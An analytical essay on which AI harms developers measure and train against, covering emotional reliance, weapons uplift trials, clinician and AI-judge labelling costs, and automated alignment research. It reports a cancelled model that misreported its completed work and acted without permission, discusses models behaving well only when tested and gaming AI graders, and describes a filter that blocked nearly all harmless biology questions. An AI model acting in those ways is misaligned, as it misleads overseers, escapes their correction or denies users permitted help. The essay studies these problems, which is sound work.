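OpenAI already had some experience of measuring longer-term effects. In March 2025, a month before the update, it and the MIT Media Lab published their four-week trial of ChatGPT using GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything, while others got a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3 minutes.

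Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate these changes from the effects of holidays or the season. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Each standard deviation of extra daily use went with about 0.10 points more dependence on a five-point scale. This doesn't show that longer use causes dependence, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, and people who are becoming dependent may chat more.

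Random assignment gives better evidence about the chatbot's design. Adjusted for time spent, dependence was 0.11 points lower with the expressive voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. The adjustment weakens the comparison somewhat, because people talked to the voice versions for longer, which could itself affect dependence.

The trial also suggests that emotional language is an unreliable proxy for dependence. Text conversations had the most emotional language, and text users were more dependent than voice users with the same amount of use. But people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything, and among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. The researchers wonder whether some people come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving instead of emotional support.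 An annotator looking for affectionate messages would miss that kind of reliance.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session or answered a survey more than 72 hours late. The results therefore describe people willing to chat on a schedule, most of whom showed little sign of dependence to begin with. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

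Based on these figures, paying participants in a release test for dependence would cost OpenAI roughly $60,000 to $140,000. Dependence scores in the trial had a standard deviation of 0.73, so OpenAI would need about 700 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.11-point difference between an old version and a new one. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would reduce that to about 300 per version. The estimate uses the trial's rate of $100 per person.

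That is very little money for a company with 500 million weekly users. Time is a bigger obstacle, but OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. That left enough time for a four-week trial between most of them, though not for a six-month one.

### What the clinicians labelled

Reports of harm accumulated during the summer of 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a New York Times article about people who spiralled after asking a chatbot questions. In August, OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long chats and said it would detect distress better. These changes followed months of reports of delusions and dependence, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025).

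The larger change came in October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each area. Clinicians wrote ideal answers, advised on the approach and rated replies from different models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August, to follow the guides.

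| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that followed the guides, August GPT-5, automated score | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Replies that followed the guides, October GPT-5, automated score | 92% | 91% | 97% |
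| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The first two rows are OpenAI's initial estimates, which it warns may change a lot. Of the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. A trial the size of the one with MIT would include one or two such people.

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered half the replies undesirable, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, and a more uneven split would make it lower. Tonneau and colleagues found similar agreement among native speakers labelling hate on Twitter. Replies about mental health therefore don't seem much harder to agree on than hateful tweets, at least for clinicians, but clinicians' time is expensive. If three clinicians had each spent half an hour on every one of the roughly 1,800 replies, at $200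 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $540,000. That is $300 a reply, hundreds of times what OpenAI paid Sama for a passage, but OpenAI could still easily afford it.

It's less clear how much the model improved. On emotional reliance, the automated score implies that undesired replies fell by 94%, from 50% with the earlier GPT-5 to 3% with the new model, while clinicians found a fall of only 42%. The clinicians should have found the larger fall, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already reported was worse than GPT-5 at avoiding unhealthy reliance.

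Disagreement between clinicians explains part of the gap. If their errors were random and frequent enough to produce 71% to 77% agreement, a true fall from 50% to 3% would look like a fall of 61% to 69%. The clinicians may also have seen harder conversations. The model may also have learned to satisfy the written guides more than it learned to satisfy clinicians, since OpenAI used the guides both to train the model and to track its performance.

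All of these labels apply to replies. A clinician can read a conversation in which someone prefers the chatbot to real people and judge whether the chatbot encouraged them to see their friends. A developer can get that label the same day and train on it directly. It doesn't show whether the person saw their friends or was less dependent a month later. OpenAI reported no such outcome, so the 80% improvement is in the chatbot's behaviour. Better replies may well reduce dependence, but the MIT trial gives some reason for caution, because personal conversations and emotional language did not affect dependence in a simple way.

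OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Suicide and self-harm had been in those tests for much longer. Yet OpenAI estimates that suicidal planning and heightened attachment affect the same share of weekly users, and clinicians' agreement on replies was in the same range for both. The severity of suicide explains that order better than the price of labelling replies does. Replies about self-harm also had the highest automated score in August, which fits the idea that models do better on harms developers have tested for longer.

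### Tests in late 2026

Companies publish *system cards* that describe a new model's safety tests. For OpenAI's October 2025 card, a language model graded emotional reliance. The category remained in later tests. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

By September 2026, OpenAI had separate tests for teenagers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance as one of six categories for users under 18, and the model did better than its predecessor on all six. OpenAI trained it not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The test conversations come from difficult cases in real use, so the scores don't show how often these problems occur. For self-harm and violence, OpenAI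 also uses conversations in which usually no single message reveals the danger. The card has no section heading for sycophancy, although tests for it could appear under a broader one.

OpenAI has gone furthest in tracking risk over time for emergencies. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In tests involving several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Emotional reliance also develops across conversations, but the summaries don't cover it. OpenAI says it may try similar methods next in biology and cybersecurity.

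The cost of labeling may be one reason OpenAI left reliance out, since it would need to work out which early signs predict later dependence. Privacy may be another reason. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but a record of someone's growing attachment would have to cover months of ordinary conversation.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, compared models from OpenAI and other companies by simulating more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model versions and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models.

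The older models from all three companies did badly, so OpenAI's thumbs-up signal can't be the whole explanation. Transluce could test those models only through developer interfaces, and they may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used.

The simulated conversations averaged about 20 messages, while participants in the MIT trial averaged around 300 over four weeks. More importantly, simulation can test how a chatbot treats someone who is in crisis or already seems attached to it, but not whether the chatbot makes a real person dependent.

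OpenAI has acknowledged that testing has concentrated on crises. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts to cover everyday worries and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. The system card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published two weeks later, includes the benchmark. Laws also concentrate on crises. According to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page published by a wellness app, two state laws now require a crisis protocol. Complying with those laws gives a company no extra reason to measure gradual dependence.

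### Why OpenAI didn't test sooner

OpenAI researched both harms before the April update but added tests for them to its release process only afterwards. It links the new sycophancy tests to the rollback. The emotional reliance tests followed months of public reports, but OpenAI hasn't explained why it added them.

The price of labels doesn't explain this delay well. Tests for sycophancy were already available, and OpenAI organised the clinicians' work within about six months of the rollback. The time it takes to observe dependence is a more plausible obstacle, but OpenAI avoided that wait by labelling replies, which it could have done earlier. How hard labels were to get therefore explains OpenAI's choice of test better than its timing.

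Commercial incentives may have mattered more. OpenAI looked at usage patterns, among other things, in A/B tests, and people who are attached to a chatbot presumably use it more. Yet OpenAI withdrew the April update within days even though users in the test had liked it, and it now trains ChatGPT to encourage people to spend time with others. Public complaints had given OpenAI a strong reason to withdraw the April model, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what it would do if a popular model harmed people without anybody noticing. A better test would be whether OpenAI accepts a lasting fall in use by its most attached users, but it hasn't published figures on that.

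OpenAI's explanation is partly that the problem was new. In May 2025 it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That reasonably explains why it underestimated the scale of emotional reliance, but it explains sycophancy less well, because staff had already discussed it. Emotional dependence on chatbots was not new either, since the MIT trial's paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024 of people attached to the companion app Replika.

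Companies could also have given these harms low priority because their size was uncertain. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review of 119 papers on mental health harms from chatbots concluded that it remains unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users. A company that wanted evidence of serious harm before paying for better measurement might have put off that measurement for a long time.

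Internal records could help separate these explanations, especially any that show who proposed a test for sycophancy or reliance before April 2025 and why OpenAI didn't adopt it. Litigation might make such records public, as it did with Instagram's survey slides. According to Digital Watch, OpenAI has faced a wrongful-death suit over an American teenager, but denies responsibility and says ChatGPT encouraged the user to seek help.

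## Harms that are expensive to label and got effort anyway

Biological and chemical weapons are the strongest counterexample to the idea that developers work on whichever harms are cheap to label. Few harms are harder to label, yet AI companies test their most capable models for weapons risks before release. To reduce those risks, one company has blocked large numbers of harmless requests.

### Why weapons labels cost so much

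Most people can tell that a conversation is about dangerous germs, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the chatbot's answer would have brought somebody closer to a working weapon, and there are few such specialists. A developer can't send this work to a crowdsourcing site, because accurate labels would show readers which instructions work. There are also no known attacks that resulted from such conversations, so nobody can compare the conversations that led to an attack with those that didn't.

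The specialists also disagree. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated its help 0.

In another exercise, five PhD biologists each worked with an AI expert to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. But with only five teams, the graders could easily have missed a real difference.

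For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000. That is about $55 a question, compared with the 8 cents Jo and colleagues paid for a crowdworker's label. Once the questions exist, software can mark a model's answers for almost nothing. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons rather than the most dangerous knowledge itself, because publishing questions about the latter would spread it. The benchmark is therefore a proxy, and its full name is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

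Models have since become so good at such exams that developers can learn little from a high score. On a later virology exam, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, but a developer can't tell from that result whether a beginner with access to the model could do anything dangerous in a laboratory.

### What an eight-week trial could measure

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.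 The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

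This result is weak evidence that the models were safe. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed rate of $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000, or about $1.5 million for a trial of 500 people. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, when the companies had already released newer models. The trial also measured only separate laboratory skills. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

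Computer-based studies are easier to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for longer ones. But such studies can't test manual skill, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

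One of the laboratory trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. Those companies were therefore helping to pay for a very expensive label that they couldn't train on, because it gives only one outcome per participant after eight weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies avoid working on harms because the labels cost too much.

### Assuming the worst

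Under its safety policy, Anthropic assesses whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found this "difficult to say with full confidence". It acted as though the model could, and protected it with classifiers, restricted access, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft.

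A company has less need for a label if it assumes the worst. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections for that threshold are already in place, and it may skip trials with human participants for models that don't advance the frontier. A company can therefore put a lot of effort into protecting against a harm while remaining very unsure how likely it is.

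Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows the downside of this approach for users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier detected one, a less capable model answered instead, so somebody asking about their own blood test could get the weaker model's answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard, including safeguards for other subjects such as cybersecurity.

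Anthropic then spent several weeks making the filter more precise. It rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, these changes cut the biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it missed. The extra expert work mainly helped the filter stop blocking harmless requests, because the crude version had already blocked nearly everything.

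By November, Anthropic was also basing access on who the user was. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Checking an organisation once is cheaper than asking an expert to judge every ambiguous question from its scientists, though an approved organisation can still employ somebody dangerous or lose control of its password.

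### Does a cheap proxy rescue the claim?

Someone who believes that cheap labels decide which harms get trained against could reply that this is still training on cheap labels. The developer pays experts once to draw a boundary, then trains a classifier to recognise requests that cross it. Checking whether a question is about virology costs much less than checking whether an answer would help build a weapon.

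Fable 5 fits this description fairly well. Its first biology filter was so broad that an annotator with a school education, or an AI judge, could probably have labelled most of the examples. But the experts' work continued after that first filter. Anthropic redrew the boundary within two months, and it still brings in experts to test new frontier models. It also plans to drop an automated DNA design test because it doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work.

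The reply also doesn't explain why anyone paid the experts. Almost every harm has some cheap proxy, so if a harm counts as cheap to label whenever a proxy exists, the claim fits any pattern of effort. Testing it would require specifying in advance which proxies are good enough, then checking whether harms without one get little effort.

Whether a proxy is good enough depends partly on how much else it blocks. A company can refuse nearly every biology question and still have a product to sell, but it is unlikely to launch an equally crude filter for dependence, because that would block too many ordinary conversations. The crude biology filter also created demand for better labels. It got in biologists' way, and their complaints, whether already made or only expected, gave Anthropic a commercial reason to pay for a more precise filter. Dependence has no filter for users to complain about, so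 there is no similar pressure for better labels.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception, which Karnofsky had used as his example of a harm that is hard to measure. The model was due in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the following month. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes two faults that had become worse since the previous model. The model sometimes misled users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

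Neither false reports of completed work nor unauthorised actions are especially expensive to label once a test exists. If an agent says it checked a piece of code, and the log shows that it never opened the file, software can flag the false statement. The log also shows whether the agent asked before sending an email. Some cases take more judgement. For example, a user who says "book the trip" has arguably authorised a payment. But a reviewer can usually decide from the instructions and the log, without knowing what the model was trying to achieve.

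Karnofsky worried about a different kind of deception, in which a model learns to behave well whenever it might be under test, so its logs would look normal. GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed its tests if it had been better at this. OpenAI therefore appears to have stopped a release over the kind of deception its tests could detect, which is poor evidence that companies can act on deception they can't detect.

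The comparison with GPT-4o supports a narrower version of the label-cost claim. OpenAI acted in line with its measurements both times. It released the model in April 2025, when the measurements were favourable but testers were uneasy, and didn't release in September 2026, when the measurements were unfavourable. A harm may have to be measured before it can stop a release, even if the cost of measuring it doesn't determine whether a company works on it.

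Other explanations fit the cancellation too. Customers don't want a coding agent that lies about its work. Zeff connects the decision to a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry, so publicity may have mattered. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by cancelling, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

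### Severity, law, lawsuits, news and money

At least five other things could determine which harms get effort, and they make different predictions:

- If severity is what matters, effort should follow the worst credible outcome, even when there are no victims yet. It should begin before a law or a scandal.
- A legal duty should produce a jump in effort when it takes effect, and more effort in countries that have it. Companies should concentrate on what the law asks for, such as filing reports.
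- Liability should direct effort towards harms with an identifiable victim and a cause that a court can establish. It should do less to prevent a true catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns.
- Publicity should produce effort soon after news stories, and that effort should fade when reporters move on.
- Revenue should favour harms that drive customers away. Companies should be slow to reduce a harm if doing so also reduces use of the product.

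The severity of the harm best explains the work on weapons. WMDP came out in early 2024, more than a year before the European Union's duty to assess systemic risks took effect. There was no attack to report and no victim to sue. Revenue can't easily explain why Anthropic blocked harmless biology questions, but it helps explain why Anthropic used a broad filter, since waiting for a more precise one would have delayed sales of Fable 5 by weeks or months.

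Governments have also influenced Anthropic's safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a technique for getting around Fable 5's protections prompted US export controls. By 1 July, about three weeks after the launch, both models were back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that state pressure can produce a safeguard quickly. That pressure doesn't explain the original biology filter, which was already in place at launch, unless Anthropic added it to avoid such controls.

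"Severity" here means perceived severity, which for weapons rests on very little data. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. A model that raises the annual chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000 adds 100 expected deaths a year, while one that raises it by 1 in a million adds one. No available test can tell these two probabilities apart, so estimates of the harm can differ a hundredfold depending on judgement. Companies seem to have acted on how bad the outcome would be, without a reliable estimate of how likely it is.

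Label cost also affects some of the rival explanations, because a court needs evidence that a product caused an injury and a journalist needs an example. But one well-documented death can be enough for a lawsuit and a front-page story, while a classifier may need thousands of examples. A harm that is expensive to train against can therefore still attract lawyers and reporters if it sometimes produces a clear case, which gradual loss of skills rarely does.

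### Eight harms compared

In this table, D marks an entry that published records document and J marks a judgement. All the severity ratings are judgements.

| Harm | Label cost | Severity | Legal duty | Observed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images of adults | Low (D) | Low to moderate (J) | Limited (J) | High (J) |
| Hate speech | Moderate (D) | Moderate to high (J) | Strong in some countries (D) | High, with weak results on Twitter (D) |
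| Sexual approaches to children | High (J) | Very high (J) | US companies must report apparent exploitation (D) | High (D) |
| Replies about suicide and self-harm | High (D) | Very high (J) | Crisis protocols in two US states (D) | High (D) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Very high (D) | Potentially catastrophic (J) | Risk assessment in the EU (D) | High (D) |
| Deception and unauthorised action by agents | Low when logs show it, very high when hidden (J) | Moderate now, potentially catastrophic (J) | Risk assessment in the EU (D) | High, including a cancelled release (D) |
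| Emotional reliance | High for replies, very high for outcomes (D) | Uncertain (J) | None specific (J) | Moderate, mostly since late 2025 (D) |
| Loss of skills | Very high (J) | Uncertain (J) | None specific (J) | Little visible (J) |

Labelling loss of skills would be expensive because researchers would have to test people's unaided work before and after months of using AI, and compare the results with those of similar people who didn't use it. The estimate of effort on explicit images is a judgement because platforms publish what they removed but seldom what they spent.

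Weapons and explicit images are the clearest cases for separating the effect of label cost from that of severity. Companies put a lot of effort into weapons even though that harm is expensive to label, so cheap labels aren't necessary for effort. Cheap labels could still lead companies to put more effort into explicit images than the severity of that harm justifies.

Cheap labels don't guarantee effort either, as the shortage of tests for religious and age bias and Meta's 2025 retreat both showed.

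Label cost doesn't explain why OpenAI tested for self-harm long before emotional reliance. Either severity or liability could explain it, because a suicide is both more serious than an unhealthy attachment and far easier to bring to court. But AI companies also worked on weapons risks when there had been no victims, so liability and past scandals can't be the whole explanation, at least for harms that could kill very large numbers of people.

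Sexual approaches to children are a less informative case, because severity, law and publicity are all reasons to expect high effort, and only the cost of labeling is a reason to expect less. Comparing countries where companies do and don't have a duty to report could help isolate the law's effect, but a company that builds one detection system for all its users would probably run it in both.

Loss of skills looks like the most neglected harm, but it is the least useful for working out why harms are neglected. Its labels are very expensive and its severity is uncertain. No law requires companies to act, nobody has obvious grounds to sue, and a chatbot that made people do more of their own work might lose customers. We would expect little effort under any of these explanations, so finding little effort doesn't favour one over another.

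Better measurement of a harm could help show whether companies neglect it because labels are expensive or because they are unsure how severe it is. Suppose a long independent trial found that heavy AI users lost a large part of an important skill, such as a doctor's ability to diagnose patients without help. If companies then began to train against the harm while labels were still expensive and no law or lawsuit required it, uncertainty about its severity had probably been the main obstacle. If they waited until someone found a cheap label, that would be some of the best evidence yet that label cost decides which harms get trained against.

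## Whether AI-written labels change the pattern

A language model can compare a 200-message conversation with a written definition in seconds, without a clinician's fee or strain on an annotator. If companies haven't worked on harms such as dependence because the labels were hard to get, AI judges should make that work easier. How much easier depends on why the labels were hard to get, since reading faster doesn't help when a label depends on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

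### How an AI judge applies a written policy

In December 2022 Anthropic published a training method called Constitutional AI. Its developers wrote a short list of principles, and the model criticised and rewrote its own replies to fit them. A model then compared pairs of replies and picked the one that better followed a principle. Those choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in preference training, while people still judged helpfulness. Developers could now cover another kind of harm without a new team of annotators, if the model could apply the principle. Developers now often train on material that models generate from such documents, although human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma and colleagues.

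Their study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude is a good example of how this kind of labelling works:

1. To write the main rating scales, a researcher answered questions from a model. The model invented example conversations and asked whether each was a case of no, mild, moderate or severe disempowerment potential, until the boundaries seemed clear.
2. Each finished scale defined the four levels and gave examples. On the scale for false beliefs, a chatbot that vaguely agrees there has been "a lot of debate" about 5G masts causing COVID gets a mild rating. One that confirms a user's dead mother is sending financial advice gets a severe rating. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play.
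3. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1.5 million conversations and discarded about 93% of them, such as purely technical ones.
4. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on seven scales.

At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work to read all 1.5 million. The AI judge rated at least 3,850 conversations as moderate or severe for reliance and dependency, one of the seven scales. Nguyen and colleagues used human coders and had 114 conversations in total. AI judges have therefore made it much cheaper to find conversations in which people seem dependent.

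### What stays expensive

A user who writes "I can't get through my day without you" may be dependent or exaggerating, and a reader can't tell which from a single transcript. But Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief that the chatbot had supported, and in 0.018%, the user appeared to have acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who sends an AI-written break-up message and regrets it weeks later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

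An AI can read faster than a person, but that doesn't shorten the wait for the outcome. Hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues tested in a simulated shop, avoids the wait only if a simulator can predict the outcome.

People still have to agree on what counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues decided that losing a skill is not disempowering unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered. A teacher whose pupils can no longer write an essay unaided might want a broader definition, but the AI judge will apply the one in its instructions to every conversation. This consistency can hide disagreement. Given one written definition of pity, a model could label all of Kim and colleagues' replies consistently without settling their annotators'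 disagreement.

AI labels can also be poor training targets. Sharma and colleagues found that an AI judge of whether replies were disempowering sometimes rated identical advice differently when the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on those labels could learn to add the phrase and keep telling people what to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects a similar problem in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he considers "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". One reviewer's impression doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

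### Correcting the judge's mistakes

A company that wants to know how common a harm is can let a judge label a huge sample, then have people check a few cases and correct the total:

estimated prevalence = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's label)

Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The first average covers every case the judge labeled, and the second, the correction, covers only the n cases that people checked. If the judge labels very many cases, almost all the uncertainty comes from the correction, whose variance is about Var(human − judge)/n.

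Suppose the judge reads 100,000 conversations, of which 2,000 (2%) are harmful. It catches 1,500 of these, misses 500, and wrongly flags 2,500 harmless ones. It is right 97% of the time, but it flags 4,000 conversations, so its own estimate of prevalence is 4%, double the true figure. Checking 500 random conversations will on average correct the estimate to 2%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.03/500) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

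If the company ignored the judge and used only the 500 human labels, the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/500) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

In this case the judge makes the estimate worse. A random sample of 500 contains about 10 harmful conversations but about 15 mistakes by the judge, and the number of mistakes varies more from sample to sample. A judge used this way helps only if its mistakes are rarer than harmful conversations.

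The company can improve its estimate by choosing which conversations people check. About 38% of the flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the others, so it makes sense to check far more flagged conversations than the 20 or so that a random sample would include. People could label 100 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations. The company would then estimate the number of harmful conversations in each group and add the two estimates.

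| What people check | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (judge alone) | 4.0% | 0.1 points |
| 500 random cases, ignoring the judge | 2.0% | 1.2 points |
| 500 random cases, to correct the judge | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
| 100 flagged and 400 unflagged cases | 2.0% | 0.8 points |
| 500 flagged cases only | 1.5% | 0.2 points |

Without the judge, people would have to label about 1,250 random conversations to get a margin of 0.8 points. At an estimated $300 per reply for clinicians' reviews, needing 750 fewer labels would save $225,000. Checking only flagged cases leaves out everything the judge missed, even though the result looks very precise. Even the mixed sample's margin is approximate, because it depends on finding about two missed cases among 400.

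The judge is too inaccurate to measure a rare harm well, but it is much more useful for collecting training examples. To find 1,500 harmful conversations, people would have to read 75,000 chosen at random. With the judge, they would read only the 4,000 it flagged, which cuts the reading by a factor of about 19. They would still have to read those 4,000, because most of the flags are wrong and training against every flagged reply would mostly penalise harmless ones.

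The disempowerment study reports the judge's rates without this kind of correction. The judge rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential for false beliefs. At that prevalence, the simple correction would improve on human labels alone only if the judge were wrong in fewer than about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 50 conversations, each rated on all seven scales. The judge gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can apply the scales, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure such a low error rate.

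The figure of 0.048% for people who had adopted false beliefs has a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample was huge, but it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. One false alarm in every 2,000 conversations would produce the whole figure. The team argues that a judge prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones during development. That is somewhat reassuring, but the team also warns readers not to treat its rates as precise.

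AI judges are better suited than human reviewers to measuring change over time, because a company can run the same judge on old and new conversations. When Meta retrained its reviewers, its prevalence figures jumped. Sharma and colleagues ran the same judge on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential became more common. They couldn't determine the cause, because the mix of people who left ratings may have changed over that period.

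### AI researchers start from existing benchmarks

AI can also reduce the work of fixing a harm once somebody has measured it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, social bias, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, building on what had worked for the other agents.

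Chen and colleagues scored each new model by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and a perfect result. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An AI auditor that held open-ended conversations with the models also found improvements on almost every fault. These are good signs that the agents did more than learn the tests, although agents that trained against only one benchmark didn't get results that generalised.

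For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the cost of the computers used for training, while one eight-hour human idea cost $1,200.

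This shows that AI can make mitigation much cheaper, but it also fits the claim that effort goes to harms with cheap labels. Chen and colleagues chose these ten faults partly because public benchmarks already measured them, and the ten don't include dependence on a chatbot or loss of skills. If agents can reduce any benchmarked fault for about $1,000, a developer has more reason to work on those faults first, and harms without benchmarks could fall further behind.

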